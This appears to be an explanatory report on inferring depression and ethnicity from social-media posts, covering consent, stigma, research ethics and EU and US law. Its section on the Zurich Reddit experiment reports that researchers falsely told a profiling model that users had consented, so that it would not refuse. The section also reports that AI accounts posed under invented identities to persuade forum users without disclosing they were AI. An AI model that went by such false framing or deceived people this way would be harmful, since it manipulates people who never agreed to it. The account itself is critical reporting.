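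The state can use a record of someone's distress for purposes unrelated to their care. In 2013 American border officers refused entry to Ellen Richardson, a Canadian, because of an earlier hospitalisation for depression. Ontario's privacy commissioner later found that some Canadian police forces routinely entered suicide attempts in a national database that American border officers could search. This information did not come from social media, but a wellness check prompted by an online alert can also create a police record.

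US immigration authorities also examine social media directly, for the stated purpose of security rather than health. Since 2019 the United States has required most visa applicants to list the accounts they used in the previous five years, and in June 2025 it told student visa applicants to make theirs public. In 2017 its immigration enforcement agency sought software to predict which foreigners would contribute to society and which might commit crimes, but it abandoned the automated predictions the following year.

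None of these insurance, hiring or border cases involved a model that scored people for depression. They therefore don't document the uses people fear, in which an employer rejects applicants because of such a score or an insurer charges them more. Such uses would also be hard to discover, because rejected applicants seldom learn what an employer looked at.

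## Consent, privacy expectations and stigma

Software has scored people's posts for depression or suicide risk, mostly without their consent. Supporters think this monitoring can reach people whom health services miss. Critics think it takes away people's choice of whom to tell about their health.

### The case for monitoring and the case against it

In England, where health care is free, only 37% of adults with depression get treatment, and general practitioners record fewer than half of likely cases (Ford et al., 2019, *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*). Some patients hide their symptoms from their doctor because they fear stigma or worry that an employer will see their records. If software recognised depression in their posts, a charity could show them an advertisement for its services without their having to tell anyone.

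Speed is the main attraction for health agencies. Amir and colleagues hope that experts could follow a public health programme's effects almost as they happen. After a flood, for example, an agency could compare weekly scores across counties and send counsellors where distress was rising, while a survey might take months. Supporters can also point out that platforms already analyse the same posts to sell advertising. One respondent to Ford and colleagues' survey called help for depression "Better than what it's currently used for".

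The benefits of detection depend on what happens afterward. In Britain, 54% of patients wait more than three months to start treatment other than medication, and over 12% wait more than a year, so finding more patients might mainly lengthen the queue. Existing deployments also have not shown that flagging people improves their health.

The main argument against monitoring is that it creates health information about people who disclosed none. Suppose Ana, the invented user from earlier, has posted about marking homework and sleeping badly but has never mentioned depression. If a model gives her a 46% probability of being depressed, someone else has an estimate of her health that she did not provide. She can't correct it or decide who sees it, because she doesn't know it exists.

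Monitoring may also make people less willing to write about how they feel, as opponents of Samaritans Radar feared. Of 44 people who told Ford and colleagues how low mood affected their posting, 33 already posted less at such times, although 31 of 44 said they appreciated support from friends online. If fear of monitoring made them post even less, they would lose some of that support and the software would have less to analyse. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, scanning the public's posts for depression may be premature, partly because outside scientists can't check the algorithms, which companies don't share.

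### Why "the posts are public" does not settle it

Researchers often answer objections about consent by saying that anyone can read a public post. American research rules partly support this argument. A study counts as research on human subjects if the researcher interacts with people or obtains identifiable private information, so many ethics boards do not review studies of public tweets. Twitter's 2017 privacy policy also told users that universities and public health agencies received their public posts.

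People seldom read social media platforms' policies. In a July 2016 survey of 268 people with public Twitter accounts, 61% had not known that researchers sometimes used tweets, and 43% believed that researchers needed the user's permission. If users didn't know about this use, their decision to post publicly is weak evidence that they agreed to it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why access to information does not by itself justify using it. Under this theory, the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply to it, including who should receive it and on what terms they may pass it on. A patient who tells a doctor about insomnia expects the doctor to inform a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer.

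When Ana posts "I can't sleep again", she is telling her followers about a bad night. If someone uses a model to combine that public post with several hundred others and sends the resulting depression score to a health agency, the agency receives information she never made public. The recipient, the subject and the terms of sharing have all changed.

*Together in Public*, an essay published in How We Get to Next by one of the researchers behind the 2016 survey, similarly argues that Twitter users mainly expect their own followers to read their posts, not scientists or New York Times readers. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) adds that posts stay searchable, so people can reinterpret them years later in a different context. For example, a model in 2026 could treat a joke about despair from 2014 as a symptom of depression.

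Much of the relevant material on Facebook is not public. When Ford and colleagues asked respondents who could see their posts about their state of mind, 75% said friends only and 11% said everyone.

Contextual integrity is a limited guide. Users disagree about the norms, and some regard a public post as available for any purpose. A good reason can also justify breaking a norm. For instance, doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities, whether or not the patient agrees. The theory shows which uses of posts need a justification beyond the fact that the posts are public, but it doesn't establish whether a justification is good enough. Infectious diseases are reported to protect other people, a justification that is hard to apply to depression because the main person at risk is usually the patient.

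### What users accept

The people in the 2016 survey were recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and nearly all were American. Only 21% were uncomfortable with the general idea of researchers using tweets. Their answers changed considerably with the details:

| How researchers would use the tweets | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Only a computer program analyses the tweet | 17% |
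| The tweet is one of millions | 21% |
| A researcher reads the tweet | 37% |
| The tweet is one of a few dozen | 47% |
| Researchers use the person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
| Researchers also analyse profile information, such as location and username | 55% |
| The person had later deleted the tweet | 64% |
| Nobody tells the person about the study | 67% |

Depression research combines features from both ends of this table. The datasets are large and software usually analyzes the posts, and few respondents minded either. But user-level models need a long posting history, demographic classifiers need the profile, and researchers seldom tell users that they are being studied. The survey did not ask about health, so discomfort with a depression model might well be greater.

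Respondents were much more open to researchers using their tweets if asked first. About 65% thought researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission, but if a university researcher asked, 53% would agree, only 14% would refuse outright, and the rest said it would depend. The main analysis left out 100 people with protected accounts, whose answers were more negative throughout.

In *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021) presented American Facebook users with different scenarios. The users' comfort with the research depended on who the researcher was, what the posts contained, why the researcher wanted them and whether the users knew about the collection.

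Mikal and colleagues (2016) held five focus groups specifically about depression with 26 Twitter users, some of whom had a history of it. Opinions on monitoring the population ranged from enthusiasm to opposition, but participants were far more comfortable with totals for a population than with assessments of individuals. According to the review *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, their support depended on researchers concealing users' identities. The participants were mostly young men, with an average age of about 27, according to the same review.

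In a second analysis of the same groups, *Investigating Patient Attitudes Towards the use of Social Media Data* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2017) found that participants, despite their preference for totals, were generally enthusiastic about tracking an individual's mood if that person had opted in and a mental health practitioner supervised the tracking. They seem to have objected more to assessment by strangers without permission than to individual assessment itself.

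Two British surveys give numbers for proposals about depression:

| People asked | Proposal | Would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 160 social media users, 2018 | Software analyses Facebook posts to offer help with low mood (in general) | 60% |
| 157 of the same group | The software analyses their own posts, with their consent | 44% |
| 157 of the same group | The software analyses their own posts without explicit consent | 15% |
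| 797 adults, 2025 | They share internet use data for research on detecting depression early | 74% |

The first three rows come from Ford and colleagues, who recruited many of their respondents through mental health charities. Of the 183 respondents, 114 had had depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. These people were somewhat less willing to consent than the others (41% against 53%), but with so few respondents the difference could be due to chance. Respondents' average agreement that the benefits to society outweighed the risk to their privacy was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below neutral.

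The last row comes from *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection* (Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026). Willingness was even higher, at 80%, among people who had had depression. But "internet use data" meant data such as search histories and health apps, not social media posts, and about 44% of the full sample of 2,390 wrongly thought it included the content of their emails.

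The gap between 44% and 74% doesn't show that people became more trusting between 2018 and 2025. Ford and colleagues described a system for targeting advertisements, and they were collecting answers when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. Derksen and colleagues asked about medical research, and their respondents had already joined a survey panel.

Younger people with experience of mental health problems were more wary of research using posts. *Exploring the Views of Young People* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,765 people aged 16 to 24, 82% of whom had a history of self-harm. Asked about research on their social media posts, 39% were negative and another 33% would accept it only under certain conditions. Some considered their posts more personal than their medical records. Several doubted that researchers could anonymise posts,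 since a photograph shows a face and anyone can search for a caption. Yet 68% strongly agreed that researchers should use mental health data to understand mental illness better.

### What researchers do

Tang and colleagues reviewed 67 recent studies of depression on social media and found that fewer than 12% reported approval from an ethics board. Only 36% described safeguards such as anonymisation or compliance with a platform's rules. Some of the other teams may have obtained approval or an exemption without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which.

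Tang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in the studies that took more ethical precautions, and suggest that rigour need not make models worse. This is weak evidence, because at most eight studies reported approval, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Even if the precautions did reduce accuracy, that would be a poor reason to drop them. A study that asks users to consent and complete a questionnaire will often report lower accuracy than one that labels users by keywords, because questionnaire labels are harder to predict.

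Since 2017, guidelines for health research on social media have advised researchers to consult an ethics board even if they expect an exemption, and to obtain informed consent where possible. Under these guidelines, contacting users or trying to influence them counts as an intervention and needs closer review than reading their posts. Researchers should remove identities they don't need, restrict access to sensitive data, and share it only with people who agree to protect it. They should also be cautious about linking a person's accounts on different sites, and avoid quoting posts in a form that someone could trace with a search engine.

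Quoting a post can reveal who wrote it. A journalist once found someone whose tweet was quoted in a research paper, and that person had not known about the study. Twitter's rules made identification harder to avoid because they required anyone displaying a tweet to show the exact words and the username.

The guidelines also address whether researchers should share their annotations. Public posts become more sensitive once researchers label which authors seem depressed. Removing usernames helps, but language models can now identify some pseudonymous authors from the posts themselves, so the advice on restricting access matters more than it did in 2017.

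Sound ethical rules can conflict with each other. Ford and colleagues summarise a 2019 taxonomy by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues that maps such tensions in three areas: ethics committees and the studies they fail to cover, the validity of data and models, and the consequences for the people affected. Suppose a researcher's model flags a user who seems about to attempt suicide. A team that deleted usernames to protect privacy can't offer help, while one that kept them has to decide whether to contact a stranger who never agreed to take part, based on a prediction that may well be wrong. A team needs to settle this before it collects any data, and an ethics board that regards public posts as outside its remit will not ask about it.

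### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of nearly four million users who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a symbol called a delta to replies they find persuasive. They had not agreed to the experiment, and learned in 2025 how it had used inferred traits.

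The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. They randomly assigned each of 1,061 posts to one of three methods. In the personalised method, one model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models used these traits to write 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best. A semi-automated account posted it after a short delay, without disclosing that AI had written it. The second method used only the text of the post, and the third imitated earlier replies that had won deltas.

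404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the prompt for the profiling step said users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This claim was false and was presumably meant to prevent a refusal, since the prompt also instructed the model not to worry about ethics. According to the forum's moderators, the accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

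The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post and 3% for replies by human users. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap almost completely, so there is no evidence that profiling people made the replies more persuasive. The researchers could have made their main finding, that AI replies were persuasive, without inferring anyone's ethnicity or politics. They also left out 583 posts, more than half of the total, that were later deleted, which makes all three percentages less certain.

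The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the commission nevertheless considered the risks minimal and opposed suppressing the results. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

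The defence covers only part of what the team did. Labelling each reply as AI-written would have changed how people reacted to it, but the team could have asked the moderators first, or recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the following months might come from AI. That would have made the results somewhat less realistic but given participants a choice. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand.

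The ethics commission's advice before the experiment was not binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit announced formal legal demands against them, according to 404 Media. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments (Ho (2025)). The researchers did not infer anyone's mental health, but in the same profiling step they could have looked for signs of depression as easily as for political orientation, and the replies could have exploited a user's hopelessness.

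### How labels cause stigma

A false label of depression can stigmatise someone who doesn't have it. Mikal and colleagues' participants worried about this when the user's identity was known. Some of Ford and colleagues' respondents expected software to misread them, including one with a dark sense of humour and another who worked with vulnerable young people and often shared articles about their problems. Someone wrongly labelled would find the label hard to disprove, because no blood test rules out depression and an employer might treat a denial as a sign that the person was hiding it.

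An accurate label of depression can do as much harm as a false one, or more. Respondents to Ford and colleagues' survey agreed only slightly, on average, that analysing Facebook posts would increase stigma (3.1 out of 5), but agreed more strongly that people might be "outed" as having depression (3.7). *Patient listening on social media for patient-focused drug development* cites a survey in which about 70% of people with a medical condition believed that others could use their data without their knowledge to deny them health benefits or jobs.

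A more accurate model falsely labels fewer people as depressed but can expose more people who are. Among 10,000 users, 800 of them depressed, the questionnaire-based Twitter model discussed earlier would flag 416 depressed users and 3,404 others. A model as accurate as the best eRisk system would flag 752 depressed users and about 331 others, so if someone leaked its list, 336 more people would have a real illness exposed.

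Stigma can also affect people whom no model has scored. Amir and colleagues reported that Black and Hispanic Twitter users were more likely to be depressed than White users, contrary to official figures. They named nobody, but a reader who believed the result might think differently of any Black or Hispanic person, including one who had never used Twitter. The difference may have come from the classifier's errors, yet the paper discusses possible social causes at length, which makes the difference seem more real.

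A place can acquire a label in the same way. If an agency published a map showing one town as the most depressed in its region, employers might avoid the town and residents might feel ashamed of living there. Residents could not opt out, because the label would not depend on their own posts.

Withholding all results about groups would also do harm. Amir and colleagues cite official figures showing that 46% of White Americans with a mental illness received treatment, compared with 30% of Black and 27% of Hispanic Americans. Without data by ethnicity, nobody could demonstrate that gap or argue for funding to close it. The case for publishing is good when the data come from reliable surveys, but much weaker when software has inferred both the illness and the ethnicity and nobody has measured its errors in each group.

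### Do the proposed remedies work?

One remedy is data donation, in which people choose to give researchers their posts. Amir and colleagues mention one such programme, Our Data Helps. Donors can also fill in a depression questionnaire and state their own age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers don't have to infer any of these.

Many people agree to share their social media data when asked. At an urban emergency department, 71% of patients with a social media profile consented to share their data for comparison with their medical records. Actual consent is better evidence of willingness than answers to a hypothetical survey question, but willingness varies, and many people refused to share their data in Reece and Danforth's Instagram study.

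Refusals to share data can bias the results. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 80% of men but 70% of women would share data for research on depression, which is more common in women. Researchers can correct for gender by reweighting the donors, but a tendency to keep one's feelings private is harder to correct for. Better security or payment would persuade only some of those who refuse. Of the people who definitely would not share data for research on any of the three illnesses in the survey, 80% said nothing would change their minds.

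A more basic problem is that donors can consent only for themselves. Once researchers have trained a model on donated posts, a company can apply it to millions of people who donated nothing. Donation therefore makes it much easier to justify building and testing a model, but not using it on everyone else. A health agency might get much of the speed it wants from a standing panel of donors who answer the PHQ-9 every month, without scoring anyone's posts.

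Releasing only aggregate results matches what Mikal and colleagues' participants preferred and prevents readers from learning an individual's score. But someone usually has to calculate individual scores first, and a thief or a court could still obtain them. Deleting those scores once the aggregate results are calculated would reduce this risk. Amir and colleagues suggest keeping only abstract numerical summaries of users and discarding their posts. This protects the wording of the posts, but if a model can still predict depression from the summaries, they remain health information.

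Totals for small groups can reveal individuals. Suppose an agency publishes an average depression score of 2.00 for 50 users in a town, and 2.04 the following week, after one more person joined. If the other scores have not changed, anyone who knows who joined can work out that person's score:

new user's score = 51 × 2.04 − 50 × 2.00 = 4.04

On a scale from 0 to 5, that would suggest severe symptoms. A minimum group size of 50 would not have prevented this, but rounding both averages to 2.0 or adding a small random number to each would have. Larger groups need less rounding or noise, because changing one person's score can move the average of 50 users by up to 0.1 points but the average of 1,000 by only 0.005. However, a high minimum excludes small towns or merges them with their neighbours, and rural areas may have the greatest need for better data. No minimum protects a group from stigma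 either, since in a larger group more people share the label.

Involving patients can reveal problems that researchers overlook. Before their survey, Derksen and colleagues consulted three members of the public, who asked them to include questions about fear and embarrassment. The advisers later pointed out that the sample browsing history shown to respondents contained nothing especially sensitive, such as financial details or the name of a child's school. This may be one reason seeing it made little difference to people's willingness to share.

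A few advisers cannot consent on behalf of everyone with depression, and people who volunteer for advisory panels are probably more sympathetic to research than most. Their involvement achieves little if they can comment only on the wording of a leaflet. Before Samaritans Radar launched, people who relied on Twitter for support could have warned the charity about bullies, but this would have helped only if the charity had been willing to change or abandon its plan.

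## What the law says about inferred health and demographic data

Suppose Ana, the invented user from earlier, has a diagnosis of depression in her doctor's records, and a company's model gives her a 46% probability of depression based on her posts. In the European Union, the law generally protects the company's estimate as strictly as the doctor's record. In the United States, protection for the estimate depends on who made it, how it is used and where Ana lives.

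### Inferences as sensitive data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and estimates. Article 9 adds stricter rules for special category data, which include health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may not collect, store or analyse such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age and gender are not on the list, so a company that estimates a user's age needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that is not overridden by the user's interests.

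The wording of Article 9 of the GDPR left some doubt about whether it covers inferred health data. It restricts data "revealing" ethnicity but data "concerning" health, which could mean that only direct statements about health count. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that reading in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The declarations named each official's spouse or partner, so readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing these names was processing special category data, although a name is not sensitive in itself. The case concerned sexual orientation, but the reasoning extends to health because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health.

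Later rulings went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The prohibition therefore covers false depression flags too. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability was enough. The court set no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 10% chance of depression would count. But a company that labels a named person "likely depressed" could hardly argue that it holds no health data.

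This interpretation is very broad. A surname can suggest ethnicity and a post about a sleepless night can suggest depression, so on a strict view a platform would need an Article 9 exception for almost everything it stores. That is the best argument for narrowing the rule, but it is much weaker when applied to a depression detector, which is designed to infer health information from ordinary posts.

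### Public posts and research

One of the ten exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". A tweet announcing a diagnosis fits this exception well, but a model's estimate does not, because Ana never published it. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the court held that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Facebook to use other data about it for advertising.

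Another exception covers scientific research, but only where EU or national law provides for it and researchers adopt safeguards, such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes. National laws differ, and German law, for example, lets researchers process health data without consent if the study needs the data and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied. The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the purpose for which someone else first collected the data, and excuses researchers from notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort.

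### The attempt to exclude inferences

A draft of the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, leaked in November 2025. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), by the privacy campaign group noyb, sets the draft beside the current law. Under the draft, Article 9 of the GDPR would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait of a specific person. According to PYMNTS, the draft explicitly excluded information obtained by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. Article 9 would still have covered a post saying "I have depression", but not a model's conclusion that someone has depression based on their posts about sleep.

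Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission removed this change before it published the proposal later that month. The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). Inferences therefore have the same protection under the GDPR as before.

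Two other parts of the package could still affect them. The first is a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the exception would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred data. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have tried to limit it. Under the Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the exception would cover only sensitive data that end up in a system incidentally, and would not apply where the processing needs such data for its purpose, so a depression detector could hardly qualify. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, an earlier Council text also excluded data collected through prompts. Under that text, the exception would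 not help someone who pasted Ana's posts into a chatbot and asked whether she was depressed.

The second is the definition of personal data. The Commission proposed that information should count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. A university holding post histories labelled with random numbers instead of names might then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to those histories. The Council decided to keep the current definition (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Even under the Commission's wording, the claim would have been doubtful for long histories, since AI agents have identified some forum users for a few dollars each.

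The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. The proposal would also define scientific research and relax some rules for it. Under the June draft, research should be independent and add to society's general knowledge, although it may also serve commercial interests. Without these conditions, a company could describe testing a depression product as research.

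### Emotion recognition and biometric categories

The EU AI Act's rules on inferring emotions and traits mostly depend on biometric data, such as facial images, voices and ways of moving. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The text of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data, according to the law firm Freshfields.

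Text-only inference therefore falls outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* (2025) lists inferring emotions from written text as an example of what remains allowed. The ban does cover inferring emotions from keystrokes, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. It would stop a school from using software that judges a pupil's mood from typing rhythm, but not software that analyses what the pupil typed. What pupils write is usually far more revealing than how they type, so the ban gives little protection against the kind of monitoring that American schools buy. The guidelines are not legally binding (BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*), and a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

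The medical exception is narrow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an employer could not use it to justify an emotion recognition system that monitors staff for burnout or depression.

A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health, age or gender. Names and biographies are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover a tool that guesses ethnicity from a surname. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

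| What the system infers, and from what | Banned by the AI Act? | Other duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, from the text of posts | No | Depend on the use, such as hiring or medicine |
| Emotion, from faces at work or school | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Those in the next row, where an exception applies |
| Emotion, from faces elsewhere | No | Telling people; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
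| Race, from faces | Yes, with narrow exceptions | – |
| Age or gender, from faces | No | Telling people; probably high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Ethnicity, from names | No | Depend on the use |

The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking the quality of training data and providing for human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to tell people that a system is analysing their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits was not postponed. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the date COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives for the Act's transparency rules in general.

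The amendment also makes it easier to use sensitive data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could help developers check whether a depression model works worse for Black users, as Rai and colleagues found on Facebook, because the check requires data on ethnicity.

### When a depression detector is a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. EU law covers software intended to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease in individuals, and American law has a similar test. A program sold to clinics for detecting depression would probably qualify under both, but the same code might not if a platform used it only to decide which posts a moderator should read first. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" is not decisive if the maker advertises the software for that purpose.

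In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before sale. If it uses AI, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, whose duties for such software apply from August 2028. EU guidance does not treat software meant only for epidemiological studies as a medical device, so a weekly depression index for counties would not count as one.

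American law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if those professionals can review the basis for the advice themselves. A model that returns the posts behind each symptom score is more likely to meet this condition than one that combines thousands of word weights. The exemption does not cover software that gives its results directly to patients. Another exemption covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, but not those marketed as able to detect an illness.

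### The United States

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health care providers, firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. It generally does not cover social media platforms. HIPAA protects a patient's diagnosis in her doctor's files, but if she posts the diagnosis on Facebook, the law does not restrict what Facebook infers from it.

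Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fills part of this gap. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by algorithms or machine learning. The Act treats inferring such data as collecting them, so a company needs consent to infer them unless they are necessary for something the consumer requested. Selling them requires a separate signed authorisation. Individuals can sue over violations. The Act therefore protects inferred depression much as it would a diagnosis, but it does not protect inferred ethnicity in this way.

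The Act excludes information a consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, which may include public posts. As with the GDPR's exception for public data, the better argument is that the exclusion does not cover a depression score inferred from those posts, but the Act does not say so directly.

California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone, including their "psychological trends", as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask a business for their data are entitled to its internal inferences about them, even those based on public information, although the business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. California also classes data about health and ethnicity as sensitive. But consumers generally have to tell a business to limit its use of such data, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know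 that a depression score exists. Washington requires the business to ask first.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any state. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared customers' data with Facebook and other advertisers after promising to keep the data private. The FTC considered even an email address sensitive, because it showed that someone had sought therapy. In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a data broker, of unfairly selling inferences about people's health decisions, politics and religion that it had drawn from the locations of their phones. This is the closest case to selling a list of people inferred to be depressed. But both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right, and the settlements bind only those two companies.

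### A university study

Suppose a German university downloads the public posts of 10,000 people and estimates each person's depression and ethnicity. Both estimates are special category data under the GDPR, even if the university stores them under random numbers instead of names. The university could rely on the research exception if it needs the data, can show that the study's value substantially outweighs the intrusion, and protects the estimates. It would probably also have to assess the risks in writing beforehand, because it would be processing sensitive data on a large scale.

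The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that used a commercial product to estimate race from profile pictures could not rely on this exemption. The Act bans untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but not to train models that don't identify people, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

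Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers private universities but not state universities, which are government agencies. The Act exempts research in the public interest, but only if an ethics board or similar body approves and monitors it. Many studies of public posts skip that review and could fail to qualify for the exemption.

### A platform's alert system

A platform that scans every EU user's posts for suicide risk creates health data about people who have not asked for help. The GDPR allows this with a user's explicit consent, but scanning only users who consent would miss many of those at risk. It also allows processing to save a life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That exception might cover calling an ambulance for someone unconscious, but it is unlikely to cover scanning millions of other people to find them. A national law could authorise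 scanning in the public interest, if it included suitable safeguards.

These limits help explain why Facebook did not run its full system in the EU. British law has a specific provision for using health data without consent to protect people at risk of physical or mental harm, which may be why Meta could introduce the system there.

A platform that shows helpline advertisements instead of alerting a reviewer still faces legal limits. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from targeting advertisements by using special category data to profile people, and its definition of advertising includes paid messages from charities. A platform could show a helpline to everyone in an age group, but could not sell a charity advertisements targeted at users it had inferred to be depressed.

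In the United States, HIPAA would not apply to such a platform. Washington's law appears to require residents' consent to the scan, unless the scan is necessary for a service they requested. The law has exceptions for fraud, harassment and security threats, but none specifically for suicide prevention.

### A data broker's list

A broker that sold a list of Europeans who are probably depressed would in practice need each person's explicit consent, and could not rely on a platform's assurance that users had agreed. In October 2026 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, over data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr had processed users' advertising IDs and internet addresses, along with the fact that they used Grindr, in automated auctions for advertising space. The European Data Protection Board's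 *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* reports that the regulator treated this as data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on invalid consent obtained by Grindr, and the regulator held that each company responsible must check for itself that consent is valid. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decision itself gives the fine as €8.5 million, not €8.6 million.

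In Washington the broker would need a signed authorisation from everyone on the list. In California it would have to register with the state and delete people's data on request. In January 2026 the state's privacy regulator announced a $45,000 fine against Datamasters, a data broker, for failing to register. Datamasters had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, and lists based on age and perceived race, but the fine was not for selling them. In a state with no privacy law of its own, a broker might be able to sell the list for advertising unless the FTC intervened.

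Stricter federal rules apply if the broker sells the list for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. In 2012 Spokeo, which compiled profiles partly from social networks, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed them to employers without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that law, an employer must get Ana's written permission before obtaining such a report, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers employers with at least 15 staff, also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a disability. If an employer rejected Ana because a model had labelled her depressed, she might have a claim even if she had never been ill.
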